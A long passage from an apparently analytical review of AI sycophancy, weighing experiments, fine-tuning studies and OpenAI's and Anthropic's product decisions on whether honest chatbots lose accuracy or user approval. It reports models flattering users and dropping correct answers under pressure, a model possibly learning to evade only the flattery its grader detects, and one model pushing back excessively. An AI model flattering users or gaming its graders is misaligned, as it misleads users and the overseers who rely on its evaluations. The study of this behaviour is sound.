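The control is weaker evidence on whether a better tone can make criticism popular. Friendliness had only a modest effect on trust in the adviser's integrity and no reliable effect on the other ratings. But the experiment didn't vary whether the adviser showed an understanding of the person's point of view, which is different from sounding friendly.

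### Opinions, confidence and a blunter chatbot

Rathje and colleagues studied politics instead of personal conflicts in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025). According to the summary in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), they found that sycophantic conversations made people's political attitudes more extreme and more certain. If people enjoy becoming surer of what they already thought, a developer has a commercial reason to let that happen.

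Naveed and Fain's own experiment comes closer to the choice a developer faces because it includes an ordinary chatbot. They tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The default version had no special instructions. The "objective" version had to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user offered a real reason to change it. The "soft" sycophant had to agree first and raise concerns gently, and the "hard" sycophant could never tell users they were wrong.

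Two hundred people each talked with one persona about social media moderation, the four-day week and a ban on single-use plastics. The table shows their ratings, on five-point scales, alongside the personas' accuracy on TruthfulQA when a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer.

| Persona | Accuracy under pressure | Respect, compared with objective | Satisfaction, compared with objective |
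|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| Default | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Soft sycophant | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Hard sycophant | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People liked the objective persona least and trusted it less than the default (3.73 versus 4.26). Neither sycophant scored significantly higher than the default on any of these ratings, although the hard sycophant gave up most of its correct answers under pressure. This agrees with Conlon and Schwardmann's suggestion that ordinary chatbots already provide about as much validation as people want.

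It is uncertain how much approval a company would lose by making its chatbot honest, because the objective persona was blunt as well as honest. It was instructed to "push back directly", skip unnecessary praise and stop once it had made its point. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't tell whether people disliked the persona's disagreement or its manner. The topics were also matters of opinion, so participants never saw the objective persona's advantage in accuracy.

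Participants changed their opinion in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between personas. Their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona and 3.6% with the default, but this difference became borderline significant after correction for the number of tests. Opinions moved further from neutral in 19% of discussions with the objective persona and 26 to 28% with the others. These figures fit Rathje and colleagues' finding, but they also suggest that a default chatbot makes opinions more extreme about as often as one told to flatter.

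Discussions averaged 3.57 exchanges with the objective persona and 3.38 with the default, a difference well within chance. People might be expected to cut short a conversation they don't enjoy, but the study's instructions had asked for at least four exchanges, so participants weren't free to leave whenever they liked.

In a second experiment, 198 people used the same personas to improve two emails. Those with the objective persona added about 15 words to each draft, compared with 9 for the default, but the quality of the final emails did not differ detectably. This weakens the hope that users will come to value honesty for its results, since on easy tasks honesty may not produce noticeably better ones.

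### Three weeks of conversations

Kelsey Piper compared the GPT-4o update to New Coke and predicted that people would tire of flattery, which a single session can't test. Ibrahim and colleagues ran the longest of these experiments, with 1,364 people over three weeks. They assigned most participants to a sycophantic, a neutral or a challenging version of GPT-4o for 12 conversations, and a control group used no chatbot. The topics were well chosen because flattery about them could do harm. Participants discussed things they had done or were considering that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

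From the start, participants who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood than those who used the neutral one, and the difference grew over time. They also found their conversations more helpful, felt better afterward and were more inclined to act on the chatbot's advice. By the end, they were nearly as willing to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family, a gap 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than among people who used the neutral chatbot.

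Users who received flattering answers had no better emotional well-being than the neutral group, and they were slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). But they did not rate themselves further above the average person, so the study found no sign of this kind of overconfidence.

In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels and chose the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. The other 45.4% preferred a chatbot that didn't flatter them, even though neither alternative was an appealing form of honesty. The neutral version avoided taking sides, and a second pass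 by the language model had removed any remaining validation from its replies. The challenging version was instructed to look for flaws.

None of these experiments measured whether people return voluntarily. Ibrahim and colleagues did record who dropped out. About 84% of the participants with a chatbot completed all 12 sessions, and the dropout rate did not differ significantly between the flattering, neutral and challenging versions. But participants were paid, with a $10 bonus for finishing, and had no rival product to switch to, so the result doesn't show what paying customers would do.

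The only direct evidence on whether people voluntarily return to a flattering model is the unpublished A/B test that OpenAI employees described to the New York Times. The experiments make that account more believable because they show that people like flattery for reasons that could plausibly bring them back. They can't show how much revenue a company would lose by making its model honest, because measuring that would take a months-long test on paying customers.

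### Users who notice the flattery

Some people notice sycophancy and resent it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the ChatGPT forum on Reddit in the second half of 2025. Several users had run small experiments. One gave ChatGPT deliberately weak business ideas for his startup, and it supported them all, which he called the behaviour of a "yes man". Others pretended to be a different person, or put the same question to Claude or Gemini and compared the answers. They stopped trusting ChatGPT when it contradicted itself to suit how they had phrased a question.

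The reputation argument depends on these users, since they connect the fault to the product and know of alternatives. The paper estimates that about 9% of the discussion expressed serious concern about sycophancy. That figure comes from counting words in posts that the researchers found by searching for terms like "flattery", so it doesn't measure what share of ChatGPT's users object. People who post about a chatbot's personality are also likely to pay unusual attention to it. Some of them wanted the affirmation, particularly people who were isolated or coping with trauma.

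Experimental evidence also supports a backlash. The same paper cites research in which sycophancy reduced trust when the chatbot was also very friendly, because the combination seemed insincere. This fits Goedecke's view that people object to clumsy flattery more than to flattery itself.

Participants in Cheng and colleagues' live chat were much less successful at spotting sycophancy. When they described the chatbot in their own words, 7% of those with the sycophantic version called it objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those with the critical version, a difference that was not significant. If that is typical, distrust of flattery will restrain developers mainly where users compare several chatbots.

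### Making an honest answer welcome

Isley and colleagues offer the most hopeful evidence for a developer who wants to be honest without losing approval. They distinguish deference (changing one's judgement to suit the user) from receptiveness (showing that one has taken the user's view seriously). A receptive speaker hedges, acknowledges the other person's perspective, points out common ground and puts things positively. A receptive but independent critic might tell someone who likes a bad poem that he can see its appeal, and then explain its flaws.

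The team had language models rewrite replies that told Reddit users they were in the wrong, making the replies more receptive without changing the verdict. Each of the 200 participants compared the original and rewritten replies to five posts.

| Original reply written by | Gain in quality (7-point scale) | Preference for the rewrite as more likely to be listened to (−2 to 2) | Preference for the rewrite's author as a personal adviser (−2 to 2) |
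|---|---|---|---|
| A person on Reddit | +1.50 | +1.00 | +0.99 |
| A language model | +0.13 | +0.24 | +0.20 |

People clearly liked tactful criticism more than harsh criticism. The preference was at least as strong among participants who thought the writer was in the wrong, so it didn't come from sympathy with his side.

The small gain for language models matters more to developers. The models' replies were already much more receptive than those of Reddit commenters, so there was less to improve. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments with imagined disputes, participants rated the quality of supportive replies 0.64 and 0.90 points higher than that of critical ones, which were already in GPT-4o's usual style. If tact adds only 0.13 points to such a reply, it would close between a seventh and a fifth of the gap. The comparison is rough, since the studies used different people, posts and models.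 Tact might help more with a blunt chatbot like Naveed and Fain's objective persona.

Isley and colleagues also never compared a tactful honest answer with a flattering one. Their participants were bystanders judging how someone else had been told off, and criticism is easier to appreciate when it is aimed at another person. It may still be true that honest answers can be as welcome as flattering ones, but nobody has shown this.

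The rewrites kept the original verdict in 97.9% of cases but scored much higher for sycophancy on a set of measures taken mostly from ELEPHANT, the test of social sycophancy that the Duke and Yale researchers had used to compare training stages. Some of the large rise those researchers found after supervised fine-tuning may therefore have been greater politeness. Training a model to score low on such a test could make it ruder without making it more honest, and people would approve of it less.

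Asking a model for tact can also make it more deferential. To measure deference, Isley and colleagues presented each dispute once in the user's own words and once as a neutral third-person account. A score of 0.5 means the model was equally likely to be harsher on the user in either version, and a higher score means it went easier on the user when the story was in the user's own words. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash initially scored between 0.47 and 0.50, showing no deference on this test. Simply telling Claude and Gemini to be more receptive raised their scores to 0.56 and 0.54.

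A two-step method avoided most of this. Each model first wrote its answer as usual, then revised the wording while keeping to its original judgement. Both models became much more receptive, and their deference scores stayed at 0.48 and 0.50. By Jan Leike's measure, however, writing answers twice would be a performance tax of up to about 100%. A developer might avoid that tax by training the model to give the revised kind of answer directly, which Isley and colleagues did not try.

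## Retraining models to be less sycophantic: effects on accuracy and satisfaction

The experiments on people suggest that an honest chatbot may lose some approval. Researchers can test whether it also loses ability by retraining a model to be more or less agreeable and then measuring its accuracy. If the less agreeable version is just as accurate, honesty does not reduce capability.

### Training models to be warmer

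The best-controlled study made models more agreeable instead of less. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to sound warmer and found that they made more mistakes. The models were an August 2024 version of GPT-4o and four open models from Meta, Mistral and Qwen with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Ibrahim and Hafner also worked on the three-week experiment with GPT-4o.

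The team took 3,667 chatbot answers from conversations that ChatGPT users had donated to a public dataset. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite each answer in a warmer style while preserving its exact meaning and factual accuracy, then fine-tuned the five models on the rewrites. The warmer style had more empathy, informal language and validation of the user.

The original and warm models then answered 500 questions from each of TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions) and MedQA (medicine), plus 125 that test whether a model will promote conspiracy theories. The warm models' error rates were higher than the originals' by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% depending on the test, so these increases are large.

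The team also repeated the questions with a sentence added about the user. For instance, the user might say he was feeling down, or ask for the capital of France and add that he thought it was London. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals, averaged over all models and tests.

| User's message | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
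| The question and admiration for the chatbot, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract reports a rise of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for plain questions, so it shouldn't be taken as the typical effect.

The errors on plain questions are the most surprising result, because the user had expressed no view for the models to agree with. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Warmth and honesty often conflict in the human conversations that models learn from, and raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness in earlier training. Fine-tuning for warmth could amplify either pattern.

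### Was warmth really the cause?

Almost any fine-tuning can damage a model, so the team retrained three of the models on the same conversations with the answers rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 points below. They made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions. The conversations and the training procedure are therefore unlikely to have caused the warm models' additional errors.

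The warm models also wrote shorter answers, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, but adjusting for length reduced the rise in errors only from 7.4 points to 7.0. When the team instructed the models to be warmer instead of retraining them, accuracy again tended to fall, but by less and not on every test.

The warm models also kept most of their general capability. Their scores stayed about the same on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They refused harmful requests about as often as before. A developer relying on these standard tests would have seen little wrong with the warm models, much as OpenAI saw little wrong with the April update.

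The cold models are the study's most informative result about the alignment tax, because they show that a developer can remove warmth from a model without making it less accurate. But they mostly matched the originals, so making an ordinary chatbot blunter may improve its accuracy by close to nothing. The tax on accuracy is clearly negative only in comparison with a model trained to be warm.

The study is weaker evidence that kindness itself causes mistakes. The warm style included validating language, so the training may have taught some sycophancy directly. The team also compared only 50 of the rewrites with the original answers. Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every way of making a model warm would cause mistakes. They propose training on examples of warm, honest disagreement, such as the answers of skilled therapists, but haven't tried it.

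A study of role-play also suggests that an agreeable manner and sycophancy are linked but separable. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, gave 13 small open models 275 characters to play, ranging from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and measured how often they agreed with users' opinions. In nine of the models, more agreeable characters agreed more often. But those nine models agreed less on average when playing a character than when playing none. Llama 3.1 8B, which had one of the strongest links between agreeableness and sycophancy, scored 0.36 for sycophancy as an ordinary assistant and 0.05 in character. The prompts were matters of opinion, and a keyword-search program scored the answers, so the study didn't measure accuracy.

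### Training models to resist pressure

Other researchers have tried to remove sycophancy directly, mostly the kind in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. *Sycophancy under Pressure* (2025) fine-tuned models on dialogues in which a user tries to mislead them about science. Models of several families and sizes became better at keeping their correct answers, and their accuracy stayed about the same. PinSFT, another method in the same comparison, also made models more resistant but often substantially reduced their basic accuracy. Whether removing sycophancy carries a capability tax may therefore depend on the technique.

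*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports larger gains. Its method, SMART, uses reinforcement learning to improve how a model reasons, instead of rewarding only the final answer. Results improved by 31.9% to 46.4% over a sycophantic baseline, depending on the type of sycophancy. Asking a model to think step by step often made it more sycophantic, with a loss of up to 6.4%, because it spent longer on the user's claims without any way to evaluate them.

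SMART caused what the paper calls minor losses on tests of programming, mathematics and general knowledge. These losses are a small positive alignment tax, although SMART is similar to process supervision, which Berg and colleagues had offered as an example of a negative tax.

The fix may also require little retraining. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) identified the neurons most closely associated with sycophancy in two of Google's small Gemma 2 models and retrained only those. Both models then chose sycophantic answers less often on four datasets. But choosing between two prepared answers is easier than writing an honest one, so the result may not carry over to conversations.

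Some checks for lost ability are narrow. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) measures capability as accuracy on the dataset it uses to test sycophancy, with the user's opinion removed, and states that this is not a general benchmark. A model could pass this check and still have become worse at programming. The method's reward needs no labels saying which answers are correct, so it might avoid a problem with Shapira and colleagues' proposed correction, which needs a detector that can tell when a user's belief is false.

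### Overcorrection

A model can also become too resistant to correction. Many sycophancy tests have the user object only to correct answers, so a model that ignored every objection would get a perfect score, even though real users are often right when they object.

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Users object to 30 of the answers, 20 of which are wrong, and they supply the right answer whenever they object to a wrong one. A chatbot that always gives in fixes 20 answers and spoils 10, ending with 90 correct, while one that never gives in stays at 80. The sycophantic chatbot is more accurate, even though it would fail a sycophancy test completely. If users instead objected to 20 right answers and 10 wrong ones, always giving in would reduce the total to 70, and never giving in would be more accurate.

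Models should therefore be trained to judge objections, which requires examples where the user is right. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about sound recordings, separately measures how often a model yields to misleading feedback and how well it uses correct clarifications. Its training set of 5,000 examples contains 3,750 with misleading feedback and 1,250 with correct clarifications. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* also measures how often models accept valid corrections. Without such a measure, a fall in sycophancy could simply mean that a model ignores objections, whether or not they are right.

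A chatbot that disagrees too readily can also annoy people. Anthropic described this problem in a post on users' well-being, which also reports a test from November 2025. The company gave its models the beginnings of real conversations with older versions of Claude and measured how often they changed course from the earlier replies. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 37% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Opus 4.5 10%. Anthropic had not selected the conversations for bad behavior, so some may have needed no correction, and the low percentages make the models look worse than they are.

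Anthropic says it trained Haiku 4.5 to push back, and found in testing that this "can sometimes feel excessive to the user". It reduced the tendency in Opus 4.5, and thinks this probably explains Opus 4.5's lower score. It describes the results as a trade-off between friendliness and sycophancy. This is a rare case of a developer saying that it made a model less willing to disagree partly because of how disagreement felt to users.

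Opus 4.5 was still much less sycophantic than its predecessor on Anthropic's main test, in which one model plays a user over dozens of exchanges and another grades the conversation. All three new models scored 70 to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 for sycophancy and for encouraging delusions. So Anthropic seems to have removed most of the sycophancy without losing much approval, and to have had difficulty only when it tried to remove more.

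### GPT-5

OpenAI applied what it learned from the April update when it trained GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal. It also says that changing the system prompt, which OpenAI did as a stopgap in April, influences a model's answers less than training does.

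On a fixed set of prompts likely to elicit flattery, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. The standard GPT-5 scored 0.052, or 64% lower, and the version that reasons before answering scored 0.040. In early A/B tests on live traffic, sycophancy was less common with the standard GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

GPT-5 was also more accurate. On prompts typical of ChatGPT, the standard model gave 44% fewer answers with at least one major factual error than GPT-4o did. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, it scored 46%, compared with 44% for GPT-4o. These results show that a developer can greatly reduce sycophancy in a model that is more accurate overall. But OpenAI had changed almost everything about the model, so the gains in accuracy may not have come from reducing sycophancy.

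All of these figures come from OpenAI, and nobody outside the company has checked the ones from live traffic. OpenAI also used sycophancy scores both to train GPT-5 and to evaluate it. If the same kind of grader produced both sets of scores, GPT-5 may have learnt to avoid the flattery that the grader recognises and kept subtler forms. OpenAI had a similar problem in April, when it trained and evaluated the GPT-4o update using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The results from live traffic are somewhat more reassuring because those prompts weren't designed for the test, but OpenAI still needed some way to decide which answers were sycophantic.

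OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) concedes that "reducing sycophancy can come with reductions in user satisfaction". It adds that GPT-5 cut sycophancy by more than half "while also delivering other measurable gains", but does not specify whether satisfaction was one of them.

OpenAI probably knows the answer, since its A/B tests usually track ratings and usage. But neither GPT-5 document gives a figure for satisfaction or return visits. Even with those figures, it would be hard to separate the effect of reduced flattery from the effects of GPT-5's other improvements.

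Some users found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI soon made it warmer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*, the model was to use phrases such as "good question" more often, and internal tests found no increase in flattery. This is possible if a developer trains for both warmth and honesty. But Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models made more mistakes even when users had expressed no opinion, so OpenAI would also have needed to check factual accuracy.

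### Anthropic's relationship advice

Anthropic later tried to reduce social sycophancy, where there is often no correct answer to defend. Its paper *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that an automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of about 38,000 conversations in which people had asked what to do in their own lives, and in 25% of those about relationships. Claude was also twice as likely to be sycophantic when the user pushed back (18% compared with 9%).

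Anthropic wrote artificial relationship problems based on the ways users push back. During training, Claude gave two answers to each problem, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against the company's behavioural principles. Anthropic then tested the new models on real conversations in which earlier versions had flattered the user. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship advice, and it also improved on other kinds of personal advice.

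A fix for one subject seems to have helped with others, which is encouraging. But Anthropic changed many things between the two models and says it can't determine how much the new training data contributed. It also used versions of Claude as graders, and these may share some of the faults they were meant to detect. The company doesn't report whether people liked the new advice as much as the old.

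### Accuracy costs and approval costs

The results support distinguishing honesty's effect on accuracy from its effect on user approval. Each row of the table compares a less sycophantic model with a more sycophantic one. The last row, from Naveed and Fain's experiment, concerns instructions rather than retraining, but it is useful because they measured both accuracy and approval for the same chatbots. A dash means there is no comparable result.

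| Study and comparison | Sycophancy | Accuracy or ability | Users' approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues: original models against warm ones | 11 points fewer errors when the user states a false belief | 7.4 points fewer errors on plain questions | – |
| *Sycophancy under Pressure*: after training against before | Lower | About the same | – |
| SMART: after training against a sycophantic baseline | 32–46% better | Slightly worse | – |
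| OpenAI: GPT-5 against GPT-4o | 64% lower on test prompts, 69–75% lower in live traffic | 44% fewer answers with a major factual error | No figure, but OpenAI says satisfaction can fall |
| Anthropic: Haiku 4.5 against Opus 4.5 | Changed course in 37% of conversations, against 10% | – | Pushback sometimes felt excessive |
| Naveed and Fain: objective persona against default | 82% accurate under pressure, against 60% | No detectable difference in the emails people wrote | Satisfaction 0.64 points lower out of 5 |

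Retraining models to be less sycophantic had effects on accuracy ranging from a slight loss to a clear gain. The one clear loss of ability, with PinSFT, looks avoidable, because another method in the same study did not cause it. The limited evidence on immediate approval suggests that retraining lowers it. Only Naveed and Fain quantify this drop, and their figure includes the effect of bluntness.

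Greater accuracy can make up for the lost approval only where users notice it. A programmer finds out within minutes that a chatbot praised code that doesn't run, so a company selling to programmers has a good commercial reason to remove the flattery. The incentive is much weaker for personal advice, where users may never learn that an answer was one-sided.

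## ChatGPT after the rollback: usage, complaints and lawsuits

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, a less flattering model. If honesty drives users away, ChatGPT should then have lost some, or at least grown more slowly. The switch was a poor test of this, because OpenAI moved nearly everyone at once, leaving no comparison group, and GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in much more than its manner. But OpenAI had usage figures that outsiders can't see, and its decisions over the following months give some idea of what it found.

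### GPT-5 and the protest

OpenAI already had reasons to retire GPT-4o. It acknowledged instances where the model "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency", in a statement Willison quoted at the time. It also planned for ChatGPT to ask questions and help users weigh the pros and cons of decisions such as whether to leave a boyfriend, instead of giving a verdict.

Outside testers found that GPT-5 was safer. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared it with GPT-4o in October 2025. GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the condition, but it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) also found that GPT-5 responded significantly better in simulated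 crises, but still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

Some users hated the change. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on Thursday 7 August and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. On the following Tuesday, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025), Altman announced that it was back. Only paying subscribers could use it. (Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* puts the reversal within 24 hours of the removal, which may refer to an earlier promise to restore the model.)

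OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to the new model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". Neither reason is quite a preference for flattery. Users also complained about GPT-5's router, which chose the model that would answer each question. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* points out that people had got used to choosing for themselves.

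Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, analysed nearly 1,500 X posts by passionate supporters of GPT-4o from the week it went offline. Just over 33% of the posts described the chatbot as more than a tool and 22% described it as a companion, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Is Nuking Its 4o Model. China's ChatGPT Fans Aren't OK*. Even among these devoted users, neither description appeared in most of the posts. The sample can't show how common emotional bonds were among ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users, most of whom never posted about the change.

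The protest shows how quickly a small group can get a developer to reverse a decision. OpenAI had spent months making a less validating model, but within a week it was again selling the old one to the customers who most wanted it.

### Code Orange

In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack described the message to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Turley wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

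Turley's message is better evidence of an alignment tax than anything OpenAI has published about GPT-5, because he could see the usage figures and was writing to colleagues who could check them. But he was also trying to create urgency, which gave him a reason to put things starkly. The 5% was a target, not a measure of what OpenAI had lost, and nobody has reported whether daily use fell, stalled or grew more slowly than planned.

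Even if Turley was right that users didn't warm to GPT-5, reduced flattery may not have been the reason. He blamed the safer version as a whole, which was also colder in tone and handled distressed users differently. Google's rival chatbot, Gemini, was improving at the same time. eWeek's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button as Sam Altman Declares ‘Code Red’* reports that Gemini grew from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October, after Google released a popular image generator in August. OpenAI's figures would not show whether users left ChatGPT to make pictures or because it had stopped praising them.

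OpenAI responded by making ChatGPT warmer and more adjustable. In mid-October Altman wrote that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". Customers could soon choose personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly", as OpenAI had promised after the April update.

Letting users choose a personality might make an honest ChatGPT more appealing if the choice changed only the tone. The friendly and candid versions would then both tell a user that his business plan was weak, but the friendly one would say it more kindly. If the friendly version also softened its verdict, OpenAI would be offering sycophancy as an option, and the customers who chose it would often be those who most needed a second opinion. OpenAI has not published a comparison of the personalities' verdicts.

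OpenAI had also helped to document a risk of pursuing more daily use. With MIT, its researchers had analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or troubled people may use it more, so this doesn't establish that heavy use harmed them. But visits made out of dependence would count towards the 5% like any others. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company aims for "healthy engagement" and looks at return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

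### User signals and the code red

In early December Altman declared a "code red". Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that he told staff to pause side projects such as the Sora video generator for eight weeks and concentrate on ChatGPT. He also told them to make "better use of user signals", which include the kind of one-click feedback that OpenAI had partly blamed for the April update.

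The Journal's reporters give the most detailed public account of how such training affected use. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reposts a longer version of their article. According to people involved in the training, ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and recorded which they preferred. OpenAI turned these choices into a training signal, a method staff called LUPO, for "local user preference optimization".

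Early versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained heavily this way did far better than expected on LM Arena, the voting website behind the Chatbot Arena dataset, but were not much better than others at science or reasoning. Engineers kept relying on the signals for later updates, although some staff warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

The method also increased daily active users. One person who had worked on the model said, "It was not a small, statistically significant bump, but like a 'wow' bump." According to a later Journal article, republished by To Vima, people inside the company credited GPT-4o with contributing to big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025.

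These accounts go further than the employees' report that users were more likely to return to the April version. They suggest that training on user approval had a large effect on usage, and that this effect didn't depend on making the model more capable at difficult work. A competitor that refused to train on approval could therefore have lost many users.

But the "wow" comes from one unnamed person and has no number attached. It also describes the whole method, which produced flattery among other things. People choosing between two answers may prefer a clear layout, a sensible length or a direct reply, which an honest model can also offer. GPT-4o could also handle speech and images, and OpenAI made it the default for everyone in May 2024. How much of the jump came from flattery is unknown, and a developer would need to know that to estimate what it would lose by removing the flattery.

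Altman also named a measure of success in his memo, writing that OpenAI "should be at the top of things like LM arena". Bhattacharjee and colleagues had found that the site's voters clearly favoured agreeable answers to invalid moral claims. Most questions on the site don't involve such claims, so a model could reach the top without much flattery. But a model trained directly to win these votes will pick up the voters' bias unless something else in training counteracts it.

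OpenAI told the Journal it had adjusted its training so that user feedback would not have too strong an influence. A spokeswoman said the company balances that feedback with expert review and extensive testing, so that ChatGPT can become warmer "without it becoming overly agreeable". That is possible if the other rewards keep their strength, but nobody outside OpenAI can check whether they do.

Executives played down the emergency in public. In *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company to focus* (Nolan, 2025), the chief operating officer describes it as a way of focusing that many businesses use from time to time. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) reports that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said OpenAI had declared code reds before. It also notes that this one came two weeks after Google released a widely praised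 model. So the main cause was probably competition over model quality, and flattery may have had little to do with it.

Most of the memo's other priorities posed no threat to honesty. Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s ‘Code Red’ Crisis Memo Teases New Model and Ads in ChatGPT* lists speed, reliability and the ability to answer more kinds of questions. It also lists personalization, which lets ChatGPT draw on facts about the user and earlier conversations. Some doctors and victims' advocates suspect that this feature worsened some users' mental health problems, and in Meta's experiment with user profiles, such information made models agree more readily.

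After the April rollback, OpenAI kept training its models on user approval but added safeguards. Eight months later, when a rival threatened OpenAI's lead, the chief executive asked for more effective use of the same kind of data.

### The final removal of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, since the vast majority had moved to GPT-5.2.

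Few people kept choosing the flattering GPT-4o when they had a better model, but this is weak evidence that they preferred honesty, because GPT-4o was hard to reach. Only people paying at least $20 a month could use it, and they had to select it from a sub-menu for each new chat. OpenAI's percentage apparently covers everyone who uses ChatGPT. If one user in 20 paid (an invented figure), 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o. Many of the rest may never have opened the menu. A fair comparison would have offered a random sample of people both models side by side, without labels.

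Reporters disagree about how many people 0.1% represents. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) puts it at about 100,000, and the Journal says it could be hundreds of thousands. A tenth of a percent of 800 million weekly users would be 800,000, but fewer people use ChatGPT on a given day.

The successors had also become more like GPT-4o. OpenAI says that feedback from GPT-4o's supporters "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had improved personalities and let people adjust warmth and enthusiasm. So people who had moved to GPT-5.2 were not choosing the cold model that caused the protest. The usage figures fit two explanations. OpenAI may have found a way to provide the warmth without the sycophancy, in which case the tax was mostly temporary, or it may have restored some of the sycophancy too.

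More than 20,000 people signed petitions over the removal, but this time OpenAI didn't give in. Officials said in internal meetings that they were scrapping GPT-4o partly because its potential for harm was difficult to contain, according to people briefed on the decision who spoke to the Journal. In an October question-and-answer session, Altman had called GPT-4o "a model that some users really love" and said it was causing some users harm.

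So harm to users eventually influenced OpenAI's decision to remove a flattering product, but by then nearly everybody had stopped using it, and OpenAI had much less to lose by removing it than it would have had a year earlier.

### What the growth figures can show

ChatGPT kept growing throughout this period. In its account of the April update, OpenAI estimated that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week (cited in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, 2025). By October 2025 the company claimed more than 800 million. It had hoped to reach a billion by the end of that year but fell short, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). ChatGPT was close to a billion weekly users around July 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Active Users Seven Months After Target*, and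 OpenAI's recap of DevDay 2026 gives 1.2 billion for September.

| Date | Weekly users | Average monthly growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 500 million | – |
| October 2025 | over 800 million | about 7% |
| September 2026 | 1.2 billion | about 4% |

ChatGPT gained some 400 million weekly users after it became less flattering, but its growth rate fell by almost half. Neither number establishes a cause. Growth rates usually fall as a product runs out of new people to reach. GPT-5 also arrived in the middle of the first period, so the dates don't separate a flattering ChatGPT from an honest one.

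To measure how reducing flattery affected usage, one would have to know how many people would have used a flattering GPT-5. If the change had lost OpenAI 5% of its weekly users by September 2026, the total without that loss would have been about 1.26 billion instead of 1.2 billion. Either total would look like success, so outsiders couldn't detect the loss of 63 million users.

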